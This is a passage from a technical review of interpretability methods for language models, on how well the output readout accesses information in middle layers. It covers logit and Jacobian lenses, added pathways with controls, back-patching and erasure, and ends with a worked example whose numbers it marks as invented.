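Xu tested this on the final states of seven Pythia models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, using 1,024 web texts for each model. For every text, Xu replaced the state's component in the bottom 5% of directions with its average over other texts, and compared this with random changes of the same length.

The bottom-band changes moved the logits less than the random changes did, with 0.09 to 0.29 times the squared distance, but they altered the prediction 3.5 times as much in Qwen3 8B and 4.1 times as much in Qwen3 1.7B. They replaced the most likely token in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes. Per unit of squared logit distance, their effect on the prediction was 12 to 38 times as large.

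The explanation is similar to that of the toy example. A random 5% of the directions should contain 5% of the squared difference between two tokens' unembedding rows. For the two leading candidates at earlier positions in the web texts, the bottom band contained 18% to 28%. Much of this excess is common to frequent tokens in general. Pairs that Xu sampled by the tokens' average probability also had a high share, but the leading candidates' share was 1.29 to 1.59 times as large. Singular values weight rare and common tokens equally, so they can be small along a direction that separates common words from one another.

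The closest earlier observation comes from *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024), which filtered directions out of the residual stream of Llama 2 models, one layer at a time. After the final layers, removing the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same size. The comparison didn't match the lengths of the two changes. In eight of Xu's ten models, the bottom-band change had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of an unscaled random one, so matching the length was an important improvement.

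Inside the network, Cancedda found that the directions to which the readout is least sensitive seemed mainly to maintain attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that attention heads focus on when nothing else is relevant. Later layers therefore depend on signals in these directions, which gives the readout indirect access to them, though a sink helps to regulate attention and need not carry information about the text.

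### What the objection leaves standing

Large singular values also matter. In nine of Xu's ten models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom band did. The bottom band's effect varied across texts, with the median text showing almost no extra loss relative to random changes and the most affected tenth accounting for most of the total.

There is some evidence in the other direction. Xu, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi found in 2025 that task accuracy hardly changed when they removed the smallest 5% to 15% of singular values. This may be because they measured accuracy, which can stay flat while the loss rises, as it did on MMLU in the layer-removal experiments.

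Compression tests more directly which ranking to use. Xu removed 20% of the unembedding's directions without retraining. Removing those with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing random directions (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Choosing the directions whose removal gave the smallest average $F$ on separate texts raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal.

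An accessibility measure should therefore use $F$, or the exact change in the output distribution, to determine which directions belong in the subspace. Scoring a particular change means passing it through $W$, weighting the differences between logits by the model's probabilities, and comparing the result with that of random changes of the same length.

Xu's experiments cover only the final state, where no later layer can compensate or convert the information. For an update at layer 40, the same calculation estimates its direct effect, but the directions might rank quite differently once later layers have used the update.

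### A readout for things the model could say later

Every readout described so far targets the next token, but a model may hold information that it will need several words later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a lens for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it is about to. They mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

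Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to a state at layer $l$ affects the last layer's states, both at the same token $t$ and at every later token $t'$. It averages these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The J-lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_l$ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but that matrix is fitted to which states go with which outputs, while $J_l$ comes from the effects of changing the state. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the final output instead of returning the intermediate steps. The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers, but the J-lens remains interpretable in earlier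 layers where the logit lens fails.

In one example, the model was asked to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens returned "arithmetic" at early layers, then "nine" and later "seven". In the final layers it switched to the next fragment of the word. A readout aimed only at the next token would treat the arithmetic as irrelevant, because none of it affects the copied sentence.

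### Whether the model uses these concepts

To test what the model uses, Gurnee and colleagues split vectors that represent particular concepts into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of each vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and altered the state to swap its choice for another. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they used the J-lens part, compared with 5% when they used the remainder, scaled to the same length.

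This is strong evidence that variance is a poor measure of what the model can report. The result is less surprising than it first appears, because the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the output. In an experiment that depends less on that choice, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from the states across a range of layers. This barely affected performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell, to nearly zero in the strongest version of the experiment. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because the text then stored the intermediate results.

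In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens returned coherent concepts from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, after which the layers shifted to predicting the next token. These concepts accounted for less than 10% of the variance of the states at any layer. Much of the second half of the model could therefore be working with intermediate concepts yet appear to stagnate, because measures based on the whole state detect very little of this work.

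The starting depth is less certain, because the J-lens might fail in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by replacing a word's initial vector with a blend of the vectors for two country names. As they adjusted the blend, the state moved smoothly in early layers, but from about 38% depth it jumped between the two countries. This measurement didn't use the J-lens, so something probably does change there, though earlier layers could still hold concepts that the lens misses.

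The arithmetic example is in some tension with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that late layers in Llama mainly refine the current prediction, because "nine" appears before "seven", as it should if one layer's result feeds into another's. The models and methods differ, and a few examples don't show how common such sequences are. Applying the J-lens to Llama 3.1 70B on the same maths problems would allow a more direct comparison.

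### Concepts without a token of their own

All three lenses can return only vocabulary tokens. A state that represents "black hole" might produce "black", which fits "black coffee" equally well. A readout can therefore fail because no single token names the concept, even if the information is present in a suitable form.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) addresses this with a method called Concept Lens. The method takes highly ranked tokens from an existing lens as possible first tokens and has the model complete them into candidate phrases. It then puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that tells the model to keep the concept in mind, and records the states at the prompt's later words. These states provide a vector for the whole phrase, which the method compares with the original state.

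The method was tested on 2,400 sentences in each of five open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each sentence described an intermediate concept without naming it. For example, the answer to a question about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light is "event horizon", but the model should first identify the object as a black hole. With the J-lens as its source of first tokens, the method ranked the correct concept in the top ten for 36.6% of sentences on average. With a related lens, the R-lens, it did so for 54.5%. An existing method with a predefined list of concepts reached 21.7%. The scoring was somewhat lenient, because a top-ten result at any of the middle layers counted as a success.

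Most failures came from the search for candidates. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the list, it ranked in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of sentences, depending on the model and the lens. So the states often contained enough information to recognise the concept even when the full method didn't find it. In a study of deep layers, it makes sense to include the expected intermediate concepts and plausible wrong ones as candidates before treating a failed readout as evidence that a layer doesn't encode the expected concepts.

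## Testing whether information is missing or unread

*Capacity without Access*, an ICML 2026 paper, concludes that layers seem to stagnate because the output has poor access to what they encode. According to its abstract, the states of middle layers vary in many directions but project only weakly onto the subspace that matters for the output. The paper adds a minimal pathway from the middle layers to the readout and takes the resulting changes in behaviour as evidence that access is the limit. The abstract gives no figures. It also doesn't specify whether the pathway has trained weights, which affects how much the result can show.

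### Why weak projection is normal in the middle of a model

A middle layer passes its states to the next layer, not to the readout. A projection measure would therefore count the class coordinate in the introduction's two-token model as inaccessible, even though the added layer uses it fully.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, point out that training fits the unembedding only to the last state. If it gives poor results on earlier states, the cause may be that training never required those states to suit it. A broad spectrum doesn't show whether information is missing or unread either, because variance need not be usable information.

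A fairer measure of relevance includes the layers that still have to run. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, take the matrix $J_h$ of derivatives of the output logits with respect to a state $h$, which covers every later layer as well as the readout. With $p$ as the vector of output probabilities, they define

$$G_h = J_h^\top F_p J_h, \qquad F_p = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

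Moving the state by $\alpha$ along a unit vector $v$ should then change the output distribution by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top G_h v$. This is the probability-weighted sum that Xu used for the last state, carried back through the remaining layers. The prediction closely matched the measured change in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Shafran and Geva call this quantity "capacity", but in this report's terms it measures both direct and indirect access.

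In any one context, the output was sensitive to effectively only 8 to 13 directions in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones, out of several thousand, as measured by the participation ratio. So even a measure that allows for indirect access should show that most of a middle layer's variance has little effect on the current prediction. But the relevant directions change with the text. The directions that best promoted the same concept in two different contexts mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.2, so far more directions matter across many texts than in any one.

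Information can also affect the output through another token. Shafran and Geva used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and added a direction for "green" at different tokens. The final token was over three times as sensitive overall as the earlier ones, but adding the direction at the word "green", seven tokens earlier, had an estimated 3.2 times as much effect on the probability of "green" as adding it at the final token. Applying the readout at the word "green" would only predict the next token, which is a full stop.

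We would therefore expect weak projection whether the model ignores the information in its middle layers or depends on it, so the evidence for limited access has to come from the added pathway.

### What an added pathway changes

A pathway from layer $l$ to the readout can take the form

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L + \alpha M h_l)$$

where $M$ is a matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The simplest choice is to leave $M$ as the identity, so that nothing needs training. But the last state already contains $h_l$, because $h_L = h_l + U$, where $U$ is the sum of all later updates. The input to the normalisation is then

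$$h_L + \alpha h_l = (1+\alpha)\,h_l + U = (1+\alpha)\left(h_l + \frac{U}{1+\alpha}\right)$$

and the normalisation removes the factor in front. The pathway has the same effect as shrinking every later update. With $\alpha = 1$ it halves them, and as $\alpha$ grows the result approaches the logit lens at layer $l$. If behaviour changes, the reason may be that the later layers now count for less, so the change is no evidence that $h_l$ held something the readout had missed.

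A trained $M$ can move information from directions the readout ignores into directions it uses, but it can also give the model a new ability. In the two-token model without its added layer, for example, a trained $M$ could make the predictions differ between the classes, but only the model with $M$ attached would have this ability.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports a real example of the ambiguity. The models in the study counted the items in a prompt correctly at most 24% of the time, yet linear probes recovered the counts almost perfectly. The direction that encoded the count was nearly orthogonal to the unembedding rows for the digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. Chance would produce roughly the same maximum, since the largest of nine cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.03. The readout therefore seems to have no particular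 alignment with the count direction.

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, retraining either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights improved accuracy. The logit lens ranked the answer 9th after the attention retraining but 3,384th after the feed-forward retraining, barely better than before. The paper attributes the second accuracy gain to general capacity. If so, the feed-forward retraining solved the task without repairing the readout, and accuracy alone could not have revealed the difference.

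### Frozen pathways, small pathways and their controls

One reply is to use a pathway that can't learn anything. In their study of Pythia, Liu and colleagues passed each earlier state through the model's last layer before applying the final normalisation and the unembedding. This adds no weights, and the last layer may convert the state into a form the readout can use. If the readout still fails, the result is hard to interpret, because the last layer normally receives late states and may respond badly to early ones.

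Another reply is to keep the trained part very small. If $M = BA$, where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, the pathway can carry only $r$ directions. With $r = 8$ and 4,096 coordinates, it has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million for a full matrix. If $B$ starts at zero, training begins from the unmodified model. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* trains even fewer weights by retraining only the unembedding rows for the possible answers, in its case nine digits. With every layer frozen, this amounts to fitting a nine-class linear probe to the last state, so it needs the same checks as any other probe.

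Even a small pathway can learn things unrelated to layer $l$, so the same pathway should also run on other inputs:

| Input to the pathway | What a gain would reflect |
|---|---|
| The last state, $h_L$ | Retuning the readout helps, with no information from layer $l$ |
| The initial token vectors, $h_0$ | Facts about single words help, such as which words tend to follow them |
| States of layer $l$ from other texts, rescaled to equal norm | The extra weights or a typical layer-$l$ vector help, whatever the text |

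Every version needs the same number of weights, the same training texts and the same number of training steps. The comparison should use the loss on texts kept out of training, since accuracy can stay flat while the loss changes. Layer $l$ contributes only what remains after subtracting the best control:

$$\Delta = \min(\mathcal{L}_{\text{last}}, \mathcal{L}_{\text{initial}}, \mathcal{L}_{\text{shuffled}}) - \mathcal{L}_l$$

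A clearly positive $\Delta$ is good evidence that layer $l$ holds useful information that the readout doesn't get from the last state. A value near zero is less informative, because the layer might hold nothing new or later layers might already have extracted everything useful from it.

### Linear shortcuts between layers

A pathway can also learn from the model's own states, without labels. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) used least squares to fit a matrix that maps a token's state at one layer to its state at a later layer. They used 9,000 Wikipedia sentences for training and 3,000 for validation, with a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. They then compared the prediction from the mapped state with that from the actual state at the last layer.

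In the early layers of GPT-2, the shortcut's top token matched the model's own top token in 28% to 45% of cases, and was among the model's top ten in 62% to 82%. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher with the shortcut than with the logit lens. Yom Din and colleagues inspected 1,250 sets of BERT predictions by hand and judged 85.4% of the shortcut's top-five tokens plausible in context, compared with 52.8% for the logit lens.

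This is strong evidence that weak direct access doesn't imply missing information, because the map and the logit lens read the same states. The map works on one token at a time, so it can't add information from the rest of the text. But some of the match may come from common word sequences. If the current word is "United", a map from the initial vector $h_0$ could predict "States" before any layer has run. The gain over a map from $h_0$ is therefore more informative than the gain over the logit lens.

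The shortcut also can't show that later layers compute the final state in the same way, because it may predict that state from information the model never uses. The tuned lens, a method from the same year that fits its map to the output distribution instead of the final state, has the same limitation.

### Running a late state through early layers again

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found a pathway that needs no training because it uses the model's own layers. The study used two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. It selected questions for which a model answered each step correctly on its own but gave the wrong combined answer, and excluded those whose answer could be guessed from only part of the question.

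Their method, back-patching, has three steps:

1. Run the question and record one token's state at a late layer.
2. Run the question again and put that state in place of the same token's state at an earlier layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run and see whether the answer is now correct.

Across six Llama and Pythia models, back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes identifies the intermediate person only after the layers that store the second fact have run. Back-patching runs those layers again with the person already identified.

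The success rates are upper bounds, because a question counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has about 500 such combinations. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, 39% of questions would appear corrected by luck. Real combinations are far from independent, so luck probably explains much less. A fair test would choose one combination using some of the questions and apply it to the others.

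The timing evidence is also mixed. Biran and colleagues decoded states with Patchscopes, which inserts a state into another prompt and has the model describe it. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

Back-patching adds no weights, but it adds computation because some layers run twice. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) controlled for this in models that process both images and text. It back-patched the states of image tokens and, as a control, those of equivalent text prompts, to measure how much the extra computation helps by itself. In most settings, the image version gained more than the control for over half the layer combinations. The exception was factual recall in two models, where back-patching hardly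 helped and the control did better more often. A similar control for two-step questions would be to back-patch questions for which the model lacks one of the two facts.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute the idea that models solve each step in turn. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became decodable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that deeper attention layers select among them. If so, back-patching might help by giving early layers another chance to recall the right fact. They did not find this reversed order on two-step questions, so their results limit how far Biran and colleagues' explanation extends but do not directly contradict it.

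Under either explanation, a successful back-patch shows that the late state held information the model could use with more computation. So besides the information being missing or the readout not using it, a third possibility is that the remaining layers can't use the state.

### Erasing a property

Adding a pathway tests whether more access to the information would help, while erasure tests whether the model already depends on it. In erasure, the researcher removes a property from the states at one layer, lets the remaining layers run and checks whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues used this method in 2021 and, according to Shafran and Geva's summary, found that probe accuracy does not necessarily show how much the model's behaviour depends on the information.

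For two classes, let $d$ be the difference between their average states. The projection

$$h' = h - \frac{d \cdot h}{d \cdot d}\, d$$

removes the component of every state along $d$, which makes the two averages equal. The ridge formula shows what this does to a linear probe. With centred data, $X^\top Y$ depends only on the difference between the class averages, so it becomes zero and so do the probe's weights. Non-linear information can survive, as with the property "$a$ equals $b$" before any layer has computed the product.

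A fall in performance after erasure is only meaningful when compared with the effect of removing random directions that change the states by the same distance. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because the model may have other copies of the information or use a different direction from the probe's. Shafran and Geva found that moving a state along a probe's direction affected the output only 38% more than moving it along a random one. They then restricted the probes to the 128 directions to which the later layers were most sensitive. Probe accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while median steering success improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. So a property can often be read from directions the model doesn't use as well as from those it does, and erasing only the unused directions would wrongly suggest that the model ignores the property.

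Erasing the property at every token prevents attention from retrieving a copy from another token, but it also disturbs the model more. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports a related problem with swapping states in audio-language models. Swaps at the answer token had consistent effects at a late layer and almost none at layer 1. Swapping the states of all tokens could also shift the output, but sometimes opposite to the expected direction.

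Swapping in a different value of a property is often more informative than erasing the property, because a swap should produce a specific new output if the model uses that property. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether the last word of a line determines the rhyme that a model writes later. When the states for "fright" and "fear" were swapped, up to 96% of continuations from Gemma 3 27B and up to 90% from Qwen3 32B rhymed with the swapped-in word. Replacing the state with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced that rhyme. These controls rule out general disruption as the explanation, though the figures come from a single pair of words.

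One measure in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) is how far a swap reduces the probability of the original answer, for example from 0.90 to 0.05. Almost any badly chosen vector could cause such a drop. A rise in the probability of the answer that the new state should produce is much better evidence that the model read the information.

Like an erasure, a swap that has no effect can be explained in more than one way. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studied models predicting sequences from a process with hidden states. In one regime, only swaps in the late layers changed the output, and those were also the layers where the readout favoured valid tokens. Swaps in the middle layers may have had no effect because those layers are irrelevant in that regime, or because later layers rebuild the same estimate from other tokens.

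### When probes score higher than the model's answers

A gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is the most common evidence for unread information. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that models given long texts encoded the position of a relevant passage but often failed to use it in their answers, a pattern the researchers call "know but don't tell". Orgad and colleagues found that probes could indicate whether a model's answer was correct more reliably than the model's answers could.

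More recent work compares the probe and the model's answer on the same choice. Lu, Wang and Huang used sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where the person leaving is John, and "John told Mary to leave", where it is Mary. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer for "told" but not for "promised". They tested seven models on 48 items in English, Chinese and German, using a probe, the readout at each layer and ordinary prompts.

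Qwen3 14B chose the right paraphrase for 96% of sentences like the one with "told" but 58% of those like the one with "promised". The best probe scored 100% on both. The model therefore seems to represent a distinction that its answers often do not reflect. Increasing the size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters did not remove the gap.

However, the comparison favours the probe in several ways. The probe's score is the best across all layers and several combinations of tokens, while the behavioural score involves no such selection. Only one item was left out of training at a time, so its translations stayed in the training set. And because the main verb determines who leaves, a probe might score well by recognising verbs such as "promise" even if the model does not represent who is leaving. An additional test that kept the tested verbs out of training entirely gives a fairer figure.

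In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used interventions to locate such gaps within the model. He gave German texts to six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. This rules out a simple bias towards answering "human", which would shift all texts equally and leave their order unchanged. Simple classifiers based on word sequences also separated the texts, so the probe result doesn't show that the models had a concept of authorship.

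Post-training made the answers on authorship worse on average. In two models with public checkpoints, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and found that the weights responsible for the decline were in the early layers. He also found that, from the middle of the model onwards, swapping the text's states between checkpoints no longer transferred the change in answers, but swapping the states of the tokens after the text did. This fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that what late layers add to a token's state has little effect on later tokens. A probe on the text's late-layer states can therefore detect information that no longer affects the answer.

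Training can also make unused information usable. For statements containing a negation, probes scored at or near the maximum at detecting truth in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect this information until post-training. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, where they followed a probe trained only on news. A small amount of training thus changed the readout in a direction determined by the training examples, which is the risk with a trained pathway.

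None of these gaps shows that the model never uses the information. A model that can't identify AI-written text when asked may still use the same stylistic cues to continue the text in that style. A study that calls information unused should therefore specify the output for which it tested this.

### Architectures with a route from early layers

Some architectures build the extra access in from the start. Attention adds up value vectors, which each layer computes from the tokens' states. SATFormer, from Gunasekaran, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *SATFormer*, lets every later layer $n$ add some of the first layer's value vectors to its own:

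$$V'_n = V_n + g_n V_1, \qquad g_n = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_n W_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the token's normalised state. The gate $g_n$ has a separate value for each token and attention head, and can be exactly zero.

Gunasekaran and colleagues trained standard transformers and SATFormers from scratch on the same data:

| Parameters | Transformer loss | SATFormer loss |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.707 | 2.648 |
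| 340 million | 2.461 | 2.415 |
| 760 million | 2.256 | 2.242 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.152 | 2.139 |

SATFormer did better at every model size, but each figure comes from one training run and the advantage is small at the two largest sizes. Wider access to earlier layers doesn't guarantee an improvement. DenseFormer, which averages over all earlier layers, had the same loss as the standard transformer at 760 million parameters, although another dense design, MUDDFormer, reached a loss of 2.233.

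The first layer's value vectors depend only on each token's initial vector, so the route mostly restores access to word identity. This agrees with Li and Subramani's finding that word identity is harder to read from deeper layers. The gates were mostly near zero in early layers and opened in some heads of later layers. Fixing the gates at zero or at their average value made predictions worse, which is good evidence that a trained SATFormer relies on the route.

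It is weaker evidence that an existing transformer has unread information. When the whole model trains with the new route, the first layer can learn to produce different information for later layers to use, and the other layers no longer have to preserve it. The route also sends training signals directly to the first layer, which might improve learning even if later layers already had enough access to word identity. The same limitation applies to *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, which argues that standard transformers lose performance because each layer receives only the previous layer's states. A more direct test would freeze an ordinary pretrained model, train only the gates and use the controls for added pathways.

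### Four hypotheses and four tests

To determine what a group of layers contributes, a researcher should choose one property, one output that could depend on it, an earlier layer $j$ and a later layer $l$. A probe conditioned on $h_j$ then tests whether the updates between the two layers add information about the property. Erasure should remove the property only from those updates, $h_l - h_j$, because erasing it from the whole state would also remove what earlier layers contributed. Removing one direction may not be enough, so the researcher should keep removing directions until the conditional probe does no better than a probe on $h_j$ alone.

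The main hypotheses predict different combinations of results:

| Hypothesis | Conditional probe | Direct readout at $l$ | Erasure, then the remaining layers | Added pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new encoded | No gain over $h_j$ | No better than at $j$ | No more effect than random removal | No gain over the controls |
| Encoded and never used | Gain | Near chance | No more effect than random removal, even with all copies erased | Gain over the controls, if the property helps the prediction |
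| Encoded and used through later layers | Gain | Often near chance | Larger effect than random removal | Little or no gain over the controls |
| Encoded but redundant | Gain | Weak or strong | Little effect from erasing one copy, a large effect from erasing all | Little or no gain over the controls |

The main weakness in the argument from weak projection is that the direct readout can't distinguish information the model never uses from information that later layers use. Erasure separates these two cases, but erasing a single copy can't distinguish unused information from redundant information. To tell those apart, the researcher has to look for other copies, for example in the states of other tokens or the updates of neighbouring layers.

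Another version of erasure shows how the property reaches the output. The researcher subtracts the erased component from the last state but keeps all later updates as they were in the normal run, so any remaining effect on the output is direct. If the output changes only when the later layers run again on the altered state, those layers must have been using the property.

The conclusion applies only to the chosen property and output, and the same layers may give a different result for another pair. Partial redundancy is also common, so the results may fall between two rows of the table.

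### An invented set of results

The following numbers are invented. A 32-layer model answers 2,000 questions about the capital of the country where a named person was born. Ten countries appear equally often, and the people in the test set don't appear in the probe's or the pathway's training data. The researcher asks whether layers 12 to 19 contribute the country of birth, so $j = 12$ and $l = 20$.

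| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe for the country from $h_{12}$ alone | 41% |
| Probe for the country from $h_{12}$ and $h_{20}$ | 83% |
| Direct readout of the country at layer 20 | 11% |
| Model's normal accuracy on the capital | 78% |
| After erasing the country from the updates | 49% |
| After removing random directions of equal effect on the state's length | 76% |
| After erasure, with later updates kept as before | 77% |

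The pathway has rank 8 in every version, and the loss is on the correct capital in held-out questions:

| Input to the pathway | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| No pathway | 1.10 |
| State at layer 20 | 1.02 |
| Last state | 1.03 |
| Initial token vectors | 1.07 |
| Shuffled states from layer 20 | 1.10 |

The conditional probe gains 42 points, so layers 12 to 19 add information about the country. The direct readout recovers almost none of it, since its score is close to the 10% expected from guessing, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. Adding a pathway lowers the loss by 0.08, but without controls this doesn't show that the readout's poor access to layer 20 was holding the model back.

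The controls contradict that conclusion. A pathway from the last state lowers the loss by 0.07, so layer 20 accounts for only 0.01 of the improvement. If the standard error of that difference is also 0.01, the true difference could easily be zero. Erasing the country lowers accuracy by 29 points, compared with 2 for random removal, so the model does use it. If later updates are held at their original values, erasure lowers accuracy by only 1 point, so the country affects the answer almost entirely through later layers.

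The evidence best supports the conclusion that the information is encoded and used through later layers. Some redundancy probably remains, because the model still answers 49% of questions correctly after the erasure. Later layers might retrieve the country again from the person's name, and they still have access to the information that lets a probe reach 41% accuracy on $h_{12}$.

If erasing every known copy of the country had left accuracy at 76%, and the pathway from layer 20 had reached a loss of 0.90 while the controls stayed the same, the verdict would have been the opposite, with the country present but unused for this question. If erasure had changed nothing and the pathway had done no better than its controls, the next step would have been to search for other copies before concluding that the model does not use the country.
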